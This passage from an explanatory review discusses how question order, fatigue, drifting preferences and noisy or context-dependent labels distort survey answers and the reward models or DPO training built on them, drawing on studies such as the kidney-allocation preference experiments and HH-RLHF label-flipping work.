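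The quantum model also predicts that if people answer question A, then B, then A again, answering B will make their second answer to A less certain. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues objected in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014) that for many questions people would repeat their first answer, and that the standard quantum model can't account for both this and order effects. Busemeyer, a co-author of that paper, later tested the prediction with Wang on 325 people, and they reported in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (2017) that the results supported the model. Survey companies sometimes repeat a question to catch careless respondents. If Busemeyer and Wang are right, some respondents who fail this check answered carefully both times but changed their answer because of the questions in between.

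### Order in labelling and scoring

Labellers who prepare training data answer the same few questions many times, so question order can matter both within an item and across items. Kern and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Jacob Beck and others, in which people labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language on separate screens. Kern and colleagues' own layout experiment also varied which label came first. The table shows how many tweets received each label.

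| | Hate speech: asked first → second | Offensive: asked first → second |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 46.6% → 39.3% | 33.8% → 35.4% |
| Kern and colleagues, both labels for each tweet in turn | 29.6% → 28.2% | 58.5% → 58.8% |
| Kern and colleagues, one label for all tweets, then the other | 33.5% → 31.8% | 59.0% → 54.4% |

In all three comparisons, people labelled more tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first, possibly because labellers who didn't yet have an "offensive" button used the hate speech button to object to tweets that were merely rude. Labels for offensive language showed no such pattern. They dropped by a large amount only when people labelled their whole batch of up to 50 tweets for hate speech before starting on offensive language, and Kern and colleagues suggest that the labellers were tired by then.

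Scoring items one by one raises a further problem, because people learn what the scale means from the first few items. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, studied this with a task that has a correct answer. They showed 240 online workers five circles of different sizes, one at a time, and asked where each ranked in size among the five, on a ten-step scale. Workers couldn't change earlier scores. The researchers gave each of the 120 possible orders to two workers.

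Workers tended to score a circle nearer the middle of the scale when it came first, presumably to leave room for larger and smaller ones. The two smallest circles scored lower the later they appeared, while the largest scored somewhat higher.

The researchers describe this with a simple formula. If a circle appears in position $t$ and is the $r$-th smallest seen so far, its score is

$$\frac{r}{t+1}$$

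The first circle always gets 1/2, since there is nothing to compare it with. Suppose the smallest circle comes first, then three larger ones, then the second smallest. The last circle gets 2/6, less than the first, although it is bigger. Wang and Pananjady showed this sequence to 50 workers, and 40 of them failed to score the last circle above the first. Of the 25 who correctly remembered afterwards which of the two was bigger, 16 had made this mistake. In another experiment, workers gave the same five large circles an average of 9.0 out of 10 after seeing small circles, but 6.8 after already seeing the large ones once.

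Someone who scores chatbot replies one at a time may face a similar problem. A mediocre reply that follows three excellent ones could get a lower score than a worse reply that opened the session, and a reward model trained on those scores would learn the wrong ranking. Experience probably helps, since Wang and Pananjady note that full-time essay graders see enough essays to develop a good sense of the range of quality. The effect should be worst for new raters and when replies suddenly become much better or worse than raters are used to.

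Showing two replies side by side avoids much of this, but earlier pairs can still affect what the rater notices, for instance if the last few replies all contained factual errors.

### A survey with small effects

In *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys*, Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2019) found only small order effects in a survey of 11,793 Facebook users. The survey put 53 questions about the company and its products in a random order for each person. They compared answers to each question when it appeared near the start with answers when it appeared near the end. Answers to several questions differed, by at most about 0.3 standard deviations. The effect of the immediately preceding question was usually below 0.2 standard deviations.

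The largest shift among the 53 questions was 0.3 standard deviations, and most were smaller. Whether 0.3 is small depends on what the survey is for. On a yes–no question that splits people evenly, it is 15 percentage points, about twice the shift in the Clinton–Gore poll. Zhang and colleagues wanted to predict individual answers, which differ from one another by far more than 0.3 standard deviations, so they could reasonably treat the effect as minor. A developer who uses the average answer as a target can't, because averaging does not remove a shift that respondents share, just as it does not remove the effect of screen layout.

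There was also too little data to say much about particular pairs of questions. Even if everyone had finished the survey, only about 220 people would have seen one particular question directly after another, and only about 30% of the surveys were completed. Zhang and colleagues found apparent effects for about 10% of pairs, but these effects changed depending on whether they used pairs starting at odd or even positions in the survey.

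### When an algorithm picks the next question

Long surveys tire people, so researchers sometimes let an algorithm choose the questions. In *active learning*, the algorithm keeps a running estimate of what a respondent thinks and picks the question whose answer should improve that estimate most. If someone's earlier answers make their view on abortion fairly predictable, the algorithm picks a question about something else.

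Choosing which questions to ask can make a survey much shorter. Zhang and colleagues simulated this using answers people had already given to a 2016 survey of American voters. About 10 questions chosen by their algorithm predicted the remaining answers as well as 20 random ones. In the algorithm's simplest version, the best order didn't depend on anyone's answers, so it was the same for everyone. A more realistic version took the answers into account, and the order then varied widely between respondents. The question about approval of President Obama, for example, could come anywhere from second to twentieth.

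Adaptive questioning makes order effects much harder to remove. Suppose an algorithm asks probable Democrats about Gore and then Clinton, and everyone else about Clinton and then Gore. If both groups react to the order as Gallup's respondents did, Clinton's rating among probable Democrats will be about 7 points higher than it would have been in the other order. An analyst who ignores the order will mistake those points for a difference between probable Democrats and everyone else.

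Question order also depends on the learning algorithm. An algorithm built on the assumption that people weigh several features will ask different questions from one built on the assumption that they follow if–then rules, and may therefore get different answers from the same person. A later model trained on those answers is then affected by questions that were chosen for the earlier one. These effects can occur even when the algorithm chooses questions only to gain information, and a system that chooses them to serve its own goals creates further problems.

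An earlier question can give people a good reason to answer a later one differently. In *Order dependence in preference elicitation*, MacIver describes a choice between \$100 and a bet that pays \$200 if a very hard logic puzzle has a solution. Most people would take the \$100, because finding out whether the puzzle has a solution would take too much work. But suppose someone first offers them \$200 if a particular solution is correct, and they can easily check that it is. When they then get the original choice, they will take the bet. Their preference for money is the same, but they now know the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm that requires consistent answers would record different preferences depending on which offer it made first.

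Preferences may also shift as people work through an unfamiliar kind of decision, in which case the algorithm chooses later questions using answers that no longer apply. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated this with artificial respondents who chose between pairs of cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney. Each respondent assigned a weight to each feature and chose the case with the higher weighted total. Partway through, some respondents began to weigh only one feature, others went from one feature to several, and others switched to entirely new weights.

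The researchers compared random questions with two kinds of active learning. One picked the pair for which its current model's prediction was least certain. The other, a Bayesian method, tracked many possible sets of weights and picked the question that would best distinguish between them. The researchers then measured how well each method predicted the respondent's choices in 1,000 new pairs.

Before the change, both active methods did better than random questions. Their performance afterwards depended on how many features the cases had and how late the change came. With five features, the Bayesian method recovered well. When respondents narrowed their attention to their most important feature after ten questions, it overtook random questions again within about ten more. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questions,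 and sometimes worse. By then they had many outdated answers, which they kept using to choose questions.

Keswani and colleagues also tested active learning on respondents whose weights varied randomly from one question to the next, and found almost no advantage over randomly chosen questions. Active learning kept its advantage when the weights stayed fixed and respondents made occasional mistakes, especially between options they valued almost equally. Someone planning to use active learning would therefore want to know why people's answers vary, as well as how much.

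These results are better evidence about the algorithms than about people, because the artificial respondents changed their weights at a fixed point, regardless of the questions they had seen. Real respondents may change because of the questions, in which case the algorithm would help cause the shift that it then fails to track. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving recent ones more weight, but note that this requires knowing in advance that early answers are unreliable. It would also discard good data from anyone whose preferences were stable from the start.

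Choosing informative questions can change who answers, too. In a second Facebook survey, Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned about 12,600 people to an order chosen by the algorithm, a random order or an order written by a survey expert. The algorithm's order gave better predictions from the first few questions, but more people quit at the start. Three of its first four questions were among the five that people skipped most often, probably because they were controversial. Everyone in this group got the same order, so the experiment didn't test an order that adapts to each person's answers.

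### What random order can do

The usual remedy for order effects is to randomise the question order for each respondent. Order is then unrelated to people's opinions, and no question always benefits from coming first. Researchers can also measure these effects by comparing answers to a question when it comes before another one and when it comes after. *SURVEYMAN* (Tosch and Berger, 2014) describes a survey tool that randomises the order unless the survey's author forbids it, then reports which questions' answers depended on order.

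Randomizing question order doesn't measure what people think when nothing comes before the question. Averaging the two halves of the Clinton–Gore poll gives 53.5% for Clinton and 64% for Gore. The gap is 10.5 points, halfway between 18 and 3, and neither group of respondents gave that gap. It is an average over two contexts, so adding a third politician to the survey could change it.

Randomising question order also does not remove the effect from any one person's answers. If someone is asked about Gore first, that still influences their answer about Clinton. This matters little for a national average, but a chatbot that adapts to individual users would learn that influence as part of their preferences. Wang and Pananjady make a similar point about contests. A random running order is fair to skaters over many competitions, but each competition has only one order and can't be repeated in another.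 They propose correcting the scores afterwards using each item's known position, and their method often recovered the true ranking better than the raw scores did. For opinions, there is usually no true ranking to check such a correction against.

Comparisons over time also require the surrounding questions to stay the same. The Pew Research Center once asked people about three trade-offs involved in reducing the US deficit, in random order, and found that answers depended on the order. Protecting Social Security and Medicare ranked above cutting the deficit wherever the question appeared, so Pew was confident about that result. But it had asked the Social Security question in a different context in March and couldn't tell whether opinion had changed since then, so it chose not to report a trend.

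Adaptive surveys can't fully randomise question order without losing the efficiency that justifies them. One compromise is to give a randomly chosen group of respondents the questions in random order and compare their answers with everyone else's. Another is to have the algorithm occasionally pick a random question. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with a random question 5% of the time, and it didn't improve predictions. They suggest it might still help where order effects are large, but at that rate a 20-question survey would include only one random question on average.

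## Answers to the same question at different times

People sometimes answer the same question differently on another day, even when the wording, layout and order stay the same. Political scientists have argued about why since the 1960s. The reason matters when training a system on the answers, because a developer would want to follow a real change of mind but ignore a careless answer.

### Non-attitudes or bad questions

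Researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, reported that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 would have done so by chance. Party loyalty was far more stable than these answers.

Converse did not think people were really changing their minds. One reason, according to Smith's (1981) review of the debate, *Nonattitudes*, was that the national totals barely moved, so changes in each direction would have had to cancel out almost exactly. Another was that people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If opinions had been gradually evolving, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor.

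Converse proposed that some people hold a firm opinion and never change it, while the rest have no opinion and answer at random. If a share $s$ of the public has firm opinions, the share taking the same side twice is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

If 13 people in 20 take the same side in both interviews, $s$ is 0.3, so 70% of the public would be guessing. The model also predicts the answers in a third interview. Anyone who switched sides between the first two must be guessing, so the switchers should split evenly in the third. Those who kept to one side include some who did so by chance, so about 73% of this group should take the same side again. Converse found an almost perfect fit on one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. Other questions fitted less well, and he suggested that a few people really had changed their minds on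 those.

Critics blamed the questions for the changes in people's answers. Christopher Achen reanalysed the same interviews in 1975 and concluded that "Measurement error is primarily a fault of the instruments not the respondents" (quoted by Smith). On this view, most people have a steady position, but a vague question measures it imprecisely, so someone slightly in favour may answer on either side. Converse had already considered this objection in his original paper. He found that people who had shown an interest in the subject elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the same questions. This is some evidence against the critics' explanation, but interested people may also hold stronger views, which an imprecise question is less likely to record on the wrong side.

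Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, offered a third explanation. Most people have conflicting thoughts about most political issues. They answer from whichever thoughts come to mind first, and these differ from day to day, so their answers do too.

Converse's test can't distinguish this explanation from his own. Suppose nobody has a completely firm opinion and nobody guesses. Half the public says yes 77% of the time, and the other half says no 77% of the time. Once again 65% of people take the same side twice, those who switch split evenly in the third interview, and 73% of those who stayed put do so again. This is no coincidence. If a person says yes with a fixed probability $p$, the chance of switching sides and then staying on the new side is

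$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

which is exactly half the chance of switching in the first place, whatever $p$ is. The good fit is evidence against gradual conversion, but it doesn't show that 70% of the public had no opinion.

Newer data also suggest that lasting change is fairly rare. Kiley (2021) used interviews from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, to test whether people's attitudes stay changed or return to a settled baseline. An earlier article by Kiley and Stephen Vaisey had applied this test to 183 questions and found that most of the change looked temporary or like measurement error.

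Separate evidence indicates that some people answer without having an opinion. Smith cites experiments in which explicitly offering "don't know" typically raised the share choosing it by 20 to 25 percentage points. He also argues that there is no sharp line between having an attitude and not having one. Someone who has never thought about an issue may still give an answer that honestly reflects their reaction to it.

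### Why averages are steadier

Averaging many answers cancels much of their random variation. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy. The averages were much more stable over time than single answers, and with enough questions they approached the stability of party loyalty. The researchers concluded that measurement error had made people's views look less stable than they were.

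If answers to a single question correlate at $r$ between interviews, and the questions measure the same thing with independent errors, the average of $k$ questions should correlate at

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.3$, averages over ten questions correlate at 0.81. But Converse's model gives the same correlation if 30% of people take a firm and consistent side on all ten questions and 70% toss a coin for each. The coin-tossers' averages bunch near the middle, so the firm minority accounts for most of the differences between people's averages. A better test is whether averaging also makes uninterested people's answers more stable, which it wouldn't if they were guessing.

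An average also measures a broader attitude than a single survey question does. It may reliably show that someone favours a larger role for government but not what they think about public housing.

Averaging over people can also hide changes in individual answers. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes–no question twice, and 70% of them guess at random both times. About 350 people will change their answers, but the share saying yes will usually move by only about 2 percentage points. A steady national figure is therefore weak evidence that individuals have steady opinions.

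Asking one person the same question many times is more revealing, because the explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Effect of a longer gap | One person's answers over many repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting changes of mind | Less agreement | A run of one answer, then a run of the other |
| Non-attitudes | None | Always the same for some people, about half and half for others |
| Measurement error | None | Mostly one answer, with more switching near the middle |
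| Shifting considerations | None, if the mix of considerations stays the same | A mixture that reflects the person's conflicting thoughts |

### Who should get the kidney?

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online to choose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained about 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers ran two studies and analysed responses from 19 people in the first and 52 in the second.

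Three of the repeated pairs were meant to be easy and three controversial. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependants, but could work only 10 hours a week. The second would gain 20 years, had one dependant, could work 30 hours and had waited two years longer. About 63% of choices favoured the first patient.

The researchers measured *response stability*, which is how often a person made their own most common choice:

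$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{times the person made their usual choice}}{\text{times they saw the pair}}$$

Response instability is whatever remains. On the easy pairs, stability averaged at least 99%. On the controversial pairs it was 86% to 88% in the second study, and 90% for the only pair in the first study that really divided people. Instability on these pairs was therefore about 10% to 14%. (The paper's abstract gives 10% to 18%, but the results don't reach the upper figure.)

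People look more consistent in these numbers than in Converse's, partly because response stability can't fall below 50%. Someone who answered by tossing a coin ten times would score 62% on average. In the second study, two randomly chosen answers from the same person to the same controversial pair would differ roughly a fifth of the time. The equivalent figure for Converse's typical political question, asked two years apart, was 35%.

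On each controversial pair in the second study, roughly 40% of people made their usual choice at least 80% of the time, but not always. Someone choosing at random would fall in that range about 11% of the time with ten repeats and 1% of the time with twenty. Most of these people evidently leaned one way without being certain, so the results don't fit a division into firm opinions and pure guesses.

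Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes either. People took longer when they departed from their usual choice. On one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds for those answers and 9.1 for their usual ones. In the second study, people could go back when confirming each choice, but they did so less than 2% of the time. The number of details to compare wasn't the main problem, since one easy pair differed on all five features and still had 99% stability.

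Close calls were a better explanation. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, with a weight $\beta_F$ for each feature $F$. The gap between two patients' scores is then

$$\text{gap} = \left|\sum_F \beta_F (A_F - B_F)\right|$$

where $A_F$ and $B_F$ are the two patients' values for that feature. On the controversial pairs, people with a larger gap gave more stable answers, with a correlation of 0.43. The Bradley–Terry formula itself leads one to expect this. A gap of 0.2 means choosing the higher-scoring patient 55% of the time, while a gap of 4 means choosing that patient 98% of the time.

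The instability of answers to close calls is inconvenient because those answers also reveal the most about how someone weighs the features. People answer easy pairs consistently, but almost any set of weights would predict those answers. Some people may also have been indifferent between the patients in a close call, in which case choosing differently on different days needn't mean their views had changed.

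### A larger study

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with more people and eight features per patient. Of 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart on average. Those who stayed may have been more conscientious than those who dropped out, so the results could understate instability among people in general.

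Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two pairs with the most trade-offs, four features favoured each patient. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the six pairs. It was higher when the fitted weights implied a close choice, and among people who seemed to use more features.

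The researchers also wanted to know whether people's general way of deciding had changed. For each person, they fitted a separate model to the answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. They called the agreement between two sessions' models, corrected for chance, *model stability*:

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

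Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pairs on which the models agree, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance would give 50%, they score 0.6. Model stability was slightly lower when sessions were further apart, with a correlation of −0.12.

Comparing models fitted to a person's answers from different sessions can exaggerate how much the person changed, because 60 answers don't determine a decision rule exactly. Boerstler and colleagues measured this problem by creating artificial respondents who followed one rule perfectly. Models fitted to different sessions of the same artificial respondent agreed on about 88% of pairs, compared with about 80% for the same real person and about 74% for two different people. The researchers took the difference between 80% and 88% as evidence that people changed how they decided, but it could also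 arise if people kept the same weights and sometimes answered unpredictably.

### Effects on prediction

Keswani and colleagues divided people at the median on each kind of stability, which put 147 people in the stable half on both and 153 in the unstable half on both. A neural network trained on each person's own choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. The difference was 5 points with GPT-2, an older language model trained on everyone's answers together, but its predictions were worse than the first model's for every group.

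Some of this extra error is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual choice 20% of the time, a model that always predicts their usual choice will still be wrong 20% of the time.

The researchers trained models on a single session and tested them on later ones. For the unstable group, error increased significantly as people answered more questions after the training session. This held for three of the four sessions used for training, and the result for the fourth narrowly missed significance. The increase was only a few points, much smaller than the difference between the groups.

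The increase in error suggests that some preferences changed, because the error should have stayed constant if people's preferences and the noise in their answers had not changed. People may also have answered more erratically as the study went on.

### A change of mind or noise?

Some participants seem to have simplified their decisions. Keswani and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly each person's fitted model spread importance across the eight features. Entropy is 0 when one feature decides everything and about 2.1 when all eight matter equally. Among people who answered the repeated pairs consistently, it fell over the sessions as their most important feature gained weight. Some of the same researchers had assumed this kind of narrowing in their earlier simulation of active learning, and they now found signs of it in real people.

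The evidence of real change in the least stable group is weaker. The researchers report that these people made large changes to the importance they gave each feature, citing a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the total shift so far. But that total sums the squared changes between sessions, so it can never fall. It would grow even for someone whose actual weights never changed, because noisy answers make the estimated weights vary. The researchers mention random responding as a possible explanation.

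Even the simplification has more than one plausible cause. After several sessions of about 22 minutes each, people may have become tired and started looking only at the feature they cared about most. Or they may have learned through practice that the other features didn't matter much to them. Keswani and colleagues suggest that a system should follow changes caused by learning and could reasonably ignore those caused by fatigue, but both would produce the same choices.

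Choices alone often can't show whether there was a lasting change in preference. Choosing patient A twice and then patient B is weak evidence of one, because three coin flips would produce exactly one switch half the time. Ten random answers would contain exactly one switch only about 2% of the time, so six A's followed by four B's would be fairly convincing evidence. Most preference datasets repeat a question far fewer than ten times.

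Repeating questions both within and between sessions helps because disagreement within a session shows roughly how noisy the answers are, and any additional disagreement between sessions suggests that something changed. The larger kidney study's design allows this comparison, although its measure of response stability pools both kinds of repeat.

Asking people to explain their choices could also help, but their explanations may not match those choices. Participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings matched the fitted weights least well among people who gave the most consistent answers, apparently because they reported using more features than their choices reflected. The differences between groups were only borderline significant.

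### Tired labellers

People who label training data may work through thousands of items, so their standards can slip during a single job. Kern's tweet labellers seemed to tire after one pass through a batch of up to 50 tweets, which is a light workload by comparison. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, in seven batches over about ten weeks. They labelled the tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify.

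Agreement between the three students fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The students also became more likely to give the same label several times in a row, which the researchers interpret as a sign of labelling without much thought. This increase was clear for two students and weaker for the third. Harder tweets don't seem to explain the decline in agreement, since agreement hardly depended on a tweet's length or on how clearly it was in Setswana. Speed doesn't seem to explain it either. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off.

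The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three did so within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that coursework deadlines led the students to spread their work out and pay less attention. The near-perfect agreement within a minute could also mean that the students sometimes discussed the tweets, although the software hid their labels from each other. If so, part of the later decline could reflect less discussion rather than more fatigue.

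The study had only three labellers, and it measured whether they agreed with one another, not whether each would give the same label again. A direct test of fatigue would repeat some early items near the end of the job. Giving each labeller the items in a different random order would keep the same items from always being labelled when people are most tired.

### Training on answers that drift

A common way to deal with changing preferences is to give recent answers more weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, using a version of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Ordinary training looks for the model that makes all the recorded choices most probable. Their version reduces the influence of older choices by minimising, in simplified form,

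$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i}\log P(\text{choice } i)$$

where $t_i$ is the time of choice $i$, $T$ is the present, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The closer $\gamma$ is to 0, the faster the method forgets.

Giving recent answers more weight makes sense if people's preferences have changed and their latest answers are the best guide to what they want now. If the answers are merely noisy, this weighting wastes data. For example, someone who completed five sessions of the kidney study made about 300 choices. Halving the weight with each earlier session would leave the equivalent of about 169 equally weighted choices. If people tire over the sessions, the method gives the most weight to their worst answers.

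Other methods assume that the variation is noise. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each recorded choice has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being the reverse of what the person preferred, and they correct the training formula accordingly. The correction amounts to replacing the recorded share $p$ who prefer a reply with

$$\frac{p-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

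If people reverse 10% of their choices by mistake, correcting for those reversals raises a recorded 82% to 90%. But the kidney studies suggest that the reversal rate varies by question. In Boerstler's second study, people departed from their usual choice less than 1% of the time on some pairs and about 14% on others. Assuming a 10% rate everywhere would "correct" 99% agreement on an easy pair to 111%, which is impossible. The correction would also treat sincere changes of mind as mistakes.

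A third approach, which Keswani and colleagues also discuss, assumes that people are still learning what they want. The system models that learning and tries to predict their final preferences. This requires their preferences to settle eventually, which may never happen for people who weigh many features afresh in every case.

Developers could choose between these methods by checking which one best predicts people's next answers. That would often help separate lasting changes from random noise, but it wouldn't rule out fatigue. If people are getting steadily more tired, their most recent answers may well predict the next ones best.

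## What unstable answers do to a trained model

As the screen-layout experiment suggested, training on many answers averages out random errors but not shifts that respondents share.

### Random and systematic instability

Suppose 80% of people prefer reply A to reply B, but 15% of answers flip at random because people misread something or click the wrong button. Out of 100 answers, A gets 68 votes from people who prefer A and 3 from people who prefer B, so the survey records 71% for A. In a Bradley–Terry model, A's lead falls from $\log(0.80/0.20) \approx 1.39$ to $\log(0.71/0.29) \approx 0.90$, but A still scores higher than B.

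The same holds for any flip rate $\varepsilon$ below one half. If a share $p$ of people really prefer A, the correction for random flips that Chowdhury and colleagues use, run in reverse, gives

$$\text{recorded share} - \tfrac12 = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

Random flips bring every result closer to a tie but never past it. In this example, a developer would therefore need about two and a half times as many answers to be equally sure that A is ahead. The flips also shrink strong preferences more than weak ones. A reply that 99% of people prefer loses nearly two thirds of its lead (from 4.60 to 1.68), while one that 55% prefer loses less than a third (from 0.20 to 0.14). This matters if the developer later weighs the score against something else, such as cost.

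Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but the survey uses two wordings. X gets 70% of the votes against Y under the first wording and 40% under the second. If a share $w$ of the answers come from the first wording, X's overall share is

$$0.7w + 0.4(1-w) = 0.4 + 0.3w$$

X wins only if $w$, the share of answers from the first wording, is above one third. With equal numbers of answers from each wording, X gets 55% and wins. If only a quarter come from the first wording, X gets 47.5% and loses. Collecting more answers in the same proportions would only make the developer more confident in the result. The proportions may also be accidental. For example, a labelling company might reword its instructions partway through a project, so that the winner depends on how much work was left. Testing the model on held-out answers wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would contain the same mixture.

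### Unrecorded conditions and the Borda count

With more than two options, pooling can have stranger results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as the date or who is answering. They proved that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such answers ranks options by their *Borda count*, a score from a well-known voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average share of votes it gets against each of the others. With $m$ options,

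$$B(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of every pair appearing, and a model that can give any option any score.

The option with the highest Borda count is not necessarily worth the most to people on average. The table adapts an example from the proofs to three chatbot replies that three groups of people value differently.

| Reply | Value to 60% of people | To 30% | To 10% | Average value | Borda count |
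|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% |

Reply A has by far the highest average value, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others, while B beats C with 90% of the vote. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these results ranks B first, about 0.15 ahead of A, because of B's large margin over C. The model predicts that B would get 54% of the votes against A, but B got 40%. The choice of which replies to include is one of the survey conditions, and it decides the outcome here because A would have won if the survey had left out C.

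A choice between two replies shows which one a person prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on users' choices would teach the chatbot to mention the grants less, which would be slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss for low-income students.

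No method that learns only from choices can always rank options by their average value. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half. B's average is 1, so B is better. If B were instead worth 1 and −3, its average would be −1 and A would be better, but everyone would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that if hidden context adds noise independently to each option, with the same distribution for all of them, the learned ranking normally matches the ranking by average value.

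Researchers tested the effect of hidden context on reward models using HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of choices between chatbot replies. Raters had chosen the more helpful and honest reply in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third model on both halves, without including which question the raters had answered. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful information. The model trained on the helpfulness answers did so 52% of the time, the one trained on the harmlessness answers 4%, and the combined model 25%.

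As a remedy, the researchers trained models to predict a range of possible scores for each reply and ranked replies by the bottom of the range. This penalises replies that look good on one question and terrible on the other. The best version favoured the harmful reply only 13% of the time, but it was 2 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary combined model at judging which replies people found helpful.

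### How much random noise a reward model tolerates

Random flips do much less damage. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of several sizes on them. They report that the models' accuracy changed little until they flipped 30% to 40% of the labels. The predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as in the first worked example, but most stayed on the same side of it.

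*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similarly gradual decline as the share of random labels rose. A reward model trained with a quarter of the labels random scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The score was 75.7% with half of the labels random and 53.2% with all of them random. A random label is right half the time, so making half of the labels random amounts to flipping a quarter of them.

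With 30% of labels flipped, the models that Shen and colleagues trained kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. These figures can look better than they are, because guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model whose best accuracy was 70%, for example, would fall to 55% if it kept 79% of that. The lowest figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF. A model one twentieth of that size kept 89% on the same dataset, so a larger model isn't necessarily more robust.

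Wu (2026) argues in *Aligning to Illusions* that much of the damage does not show up in accuracy. Wu flipped between 10% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and used them to train reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Wu measured accuracy and the *reward margin*, the average amount by which the reply that raters preferred outscored the other one. The margin halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% flips and 4.5 points at 30%.

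Random flips are expected to shrink the scores, so the halved margin is less worrying than it sounds. For a pair of replies on which 95% of people agree, the Bradley–Terry formula alone implies that flipping 16% of answers will cut the gap between their scores roughly in half. If all the scores shrink in proportion, best-of-n will still choose the same reply. Accuracy fell more than Wu's description of it as "virtually unchanged" suggests. It dropped by 17.4 points when half the labels were flipped and the model could only guess, so a drop of 4.5 points is about a quarter of the model's original advantage over guessing.

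The noise also strengthened the correlation between a reply's score and its length, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. When half the labels were flipped, which leaves no information about what people prefer, the model still tended to rank longer replies higher. Random errors in the labels can therefore leave a model with a consistent bias.

These experiments flip labels in data that already contains an unknown amount of noise. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF raters only about 63% of the time. Wu takes this to imply that 10% to 15% of the labels are wrong, but if researchers and raters made independent mistakes equally often, each would be wrong about 24% of the time. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), which uses an automated method to flag suspicious labels, puts the figure at 39%. Many of these labels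 may record real disagreements rather than errors.

### When the flips follow a pattern

In the kidney studies, people changed their answers mainly when the choice was close. To test the effect of such changes, Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest reward margins and, in a separate test, the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close calls did far more harm. After that reversal, the smaller model and one trained on the original labels disagreed on 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as when half of all labels were reversed at random. When Wu reversed the clearest cases instead, the two models disagreed on 23%.

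This probably exaggerates the effect of people's uncertainty. Someone who can't decide between two replies might choose either, so the model would learn nothing about that pair from their answers. Wu reversed every label in the selected group, which teaches the model the opposite of what people chose. An earlier study, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), found that reversing the 20% of labels with the weakest estimated support even improved the reward model, apparently because many of those labels had been wrong.

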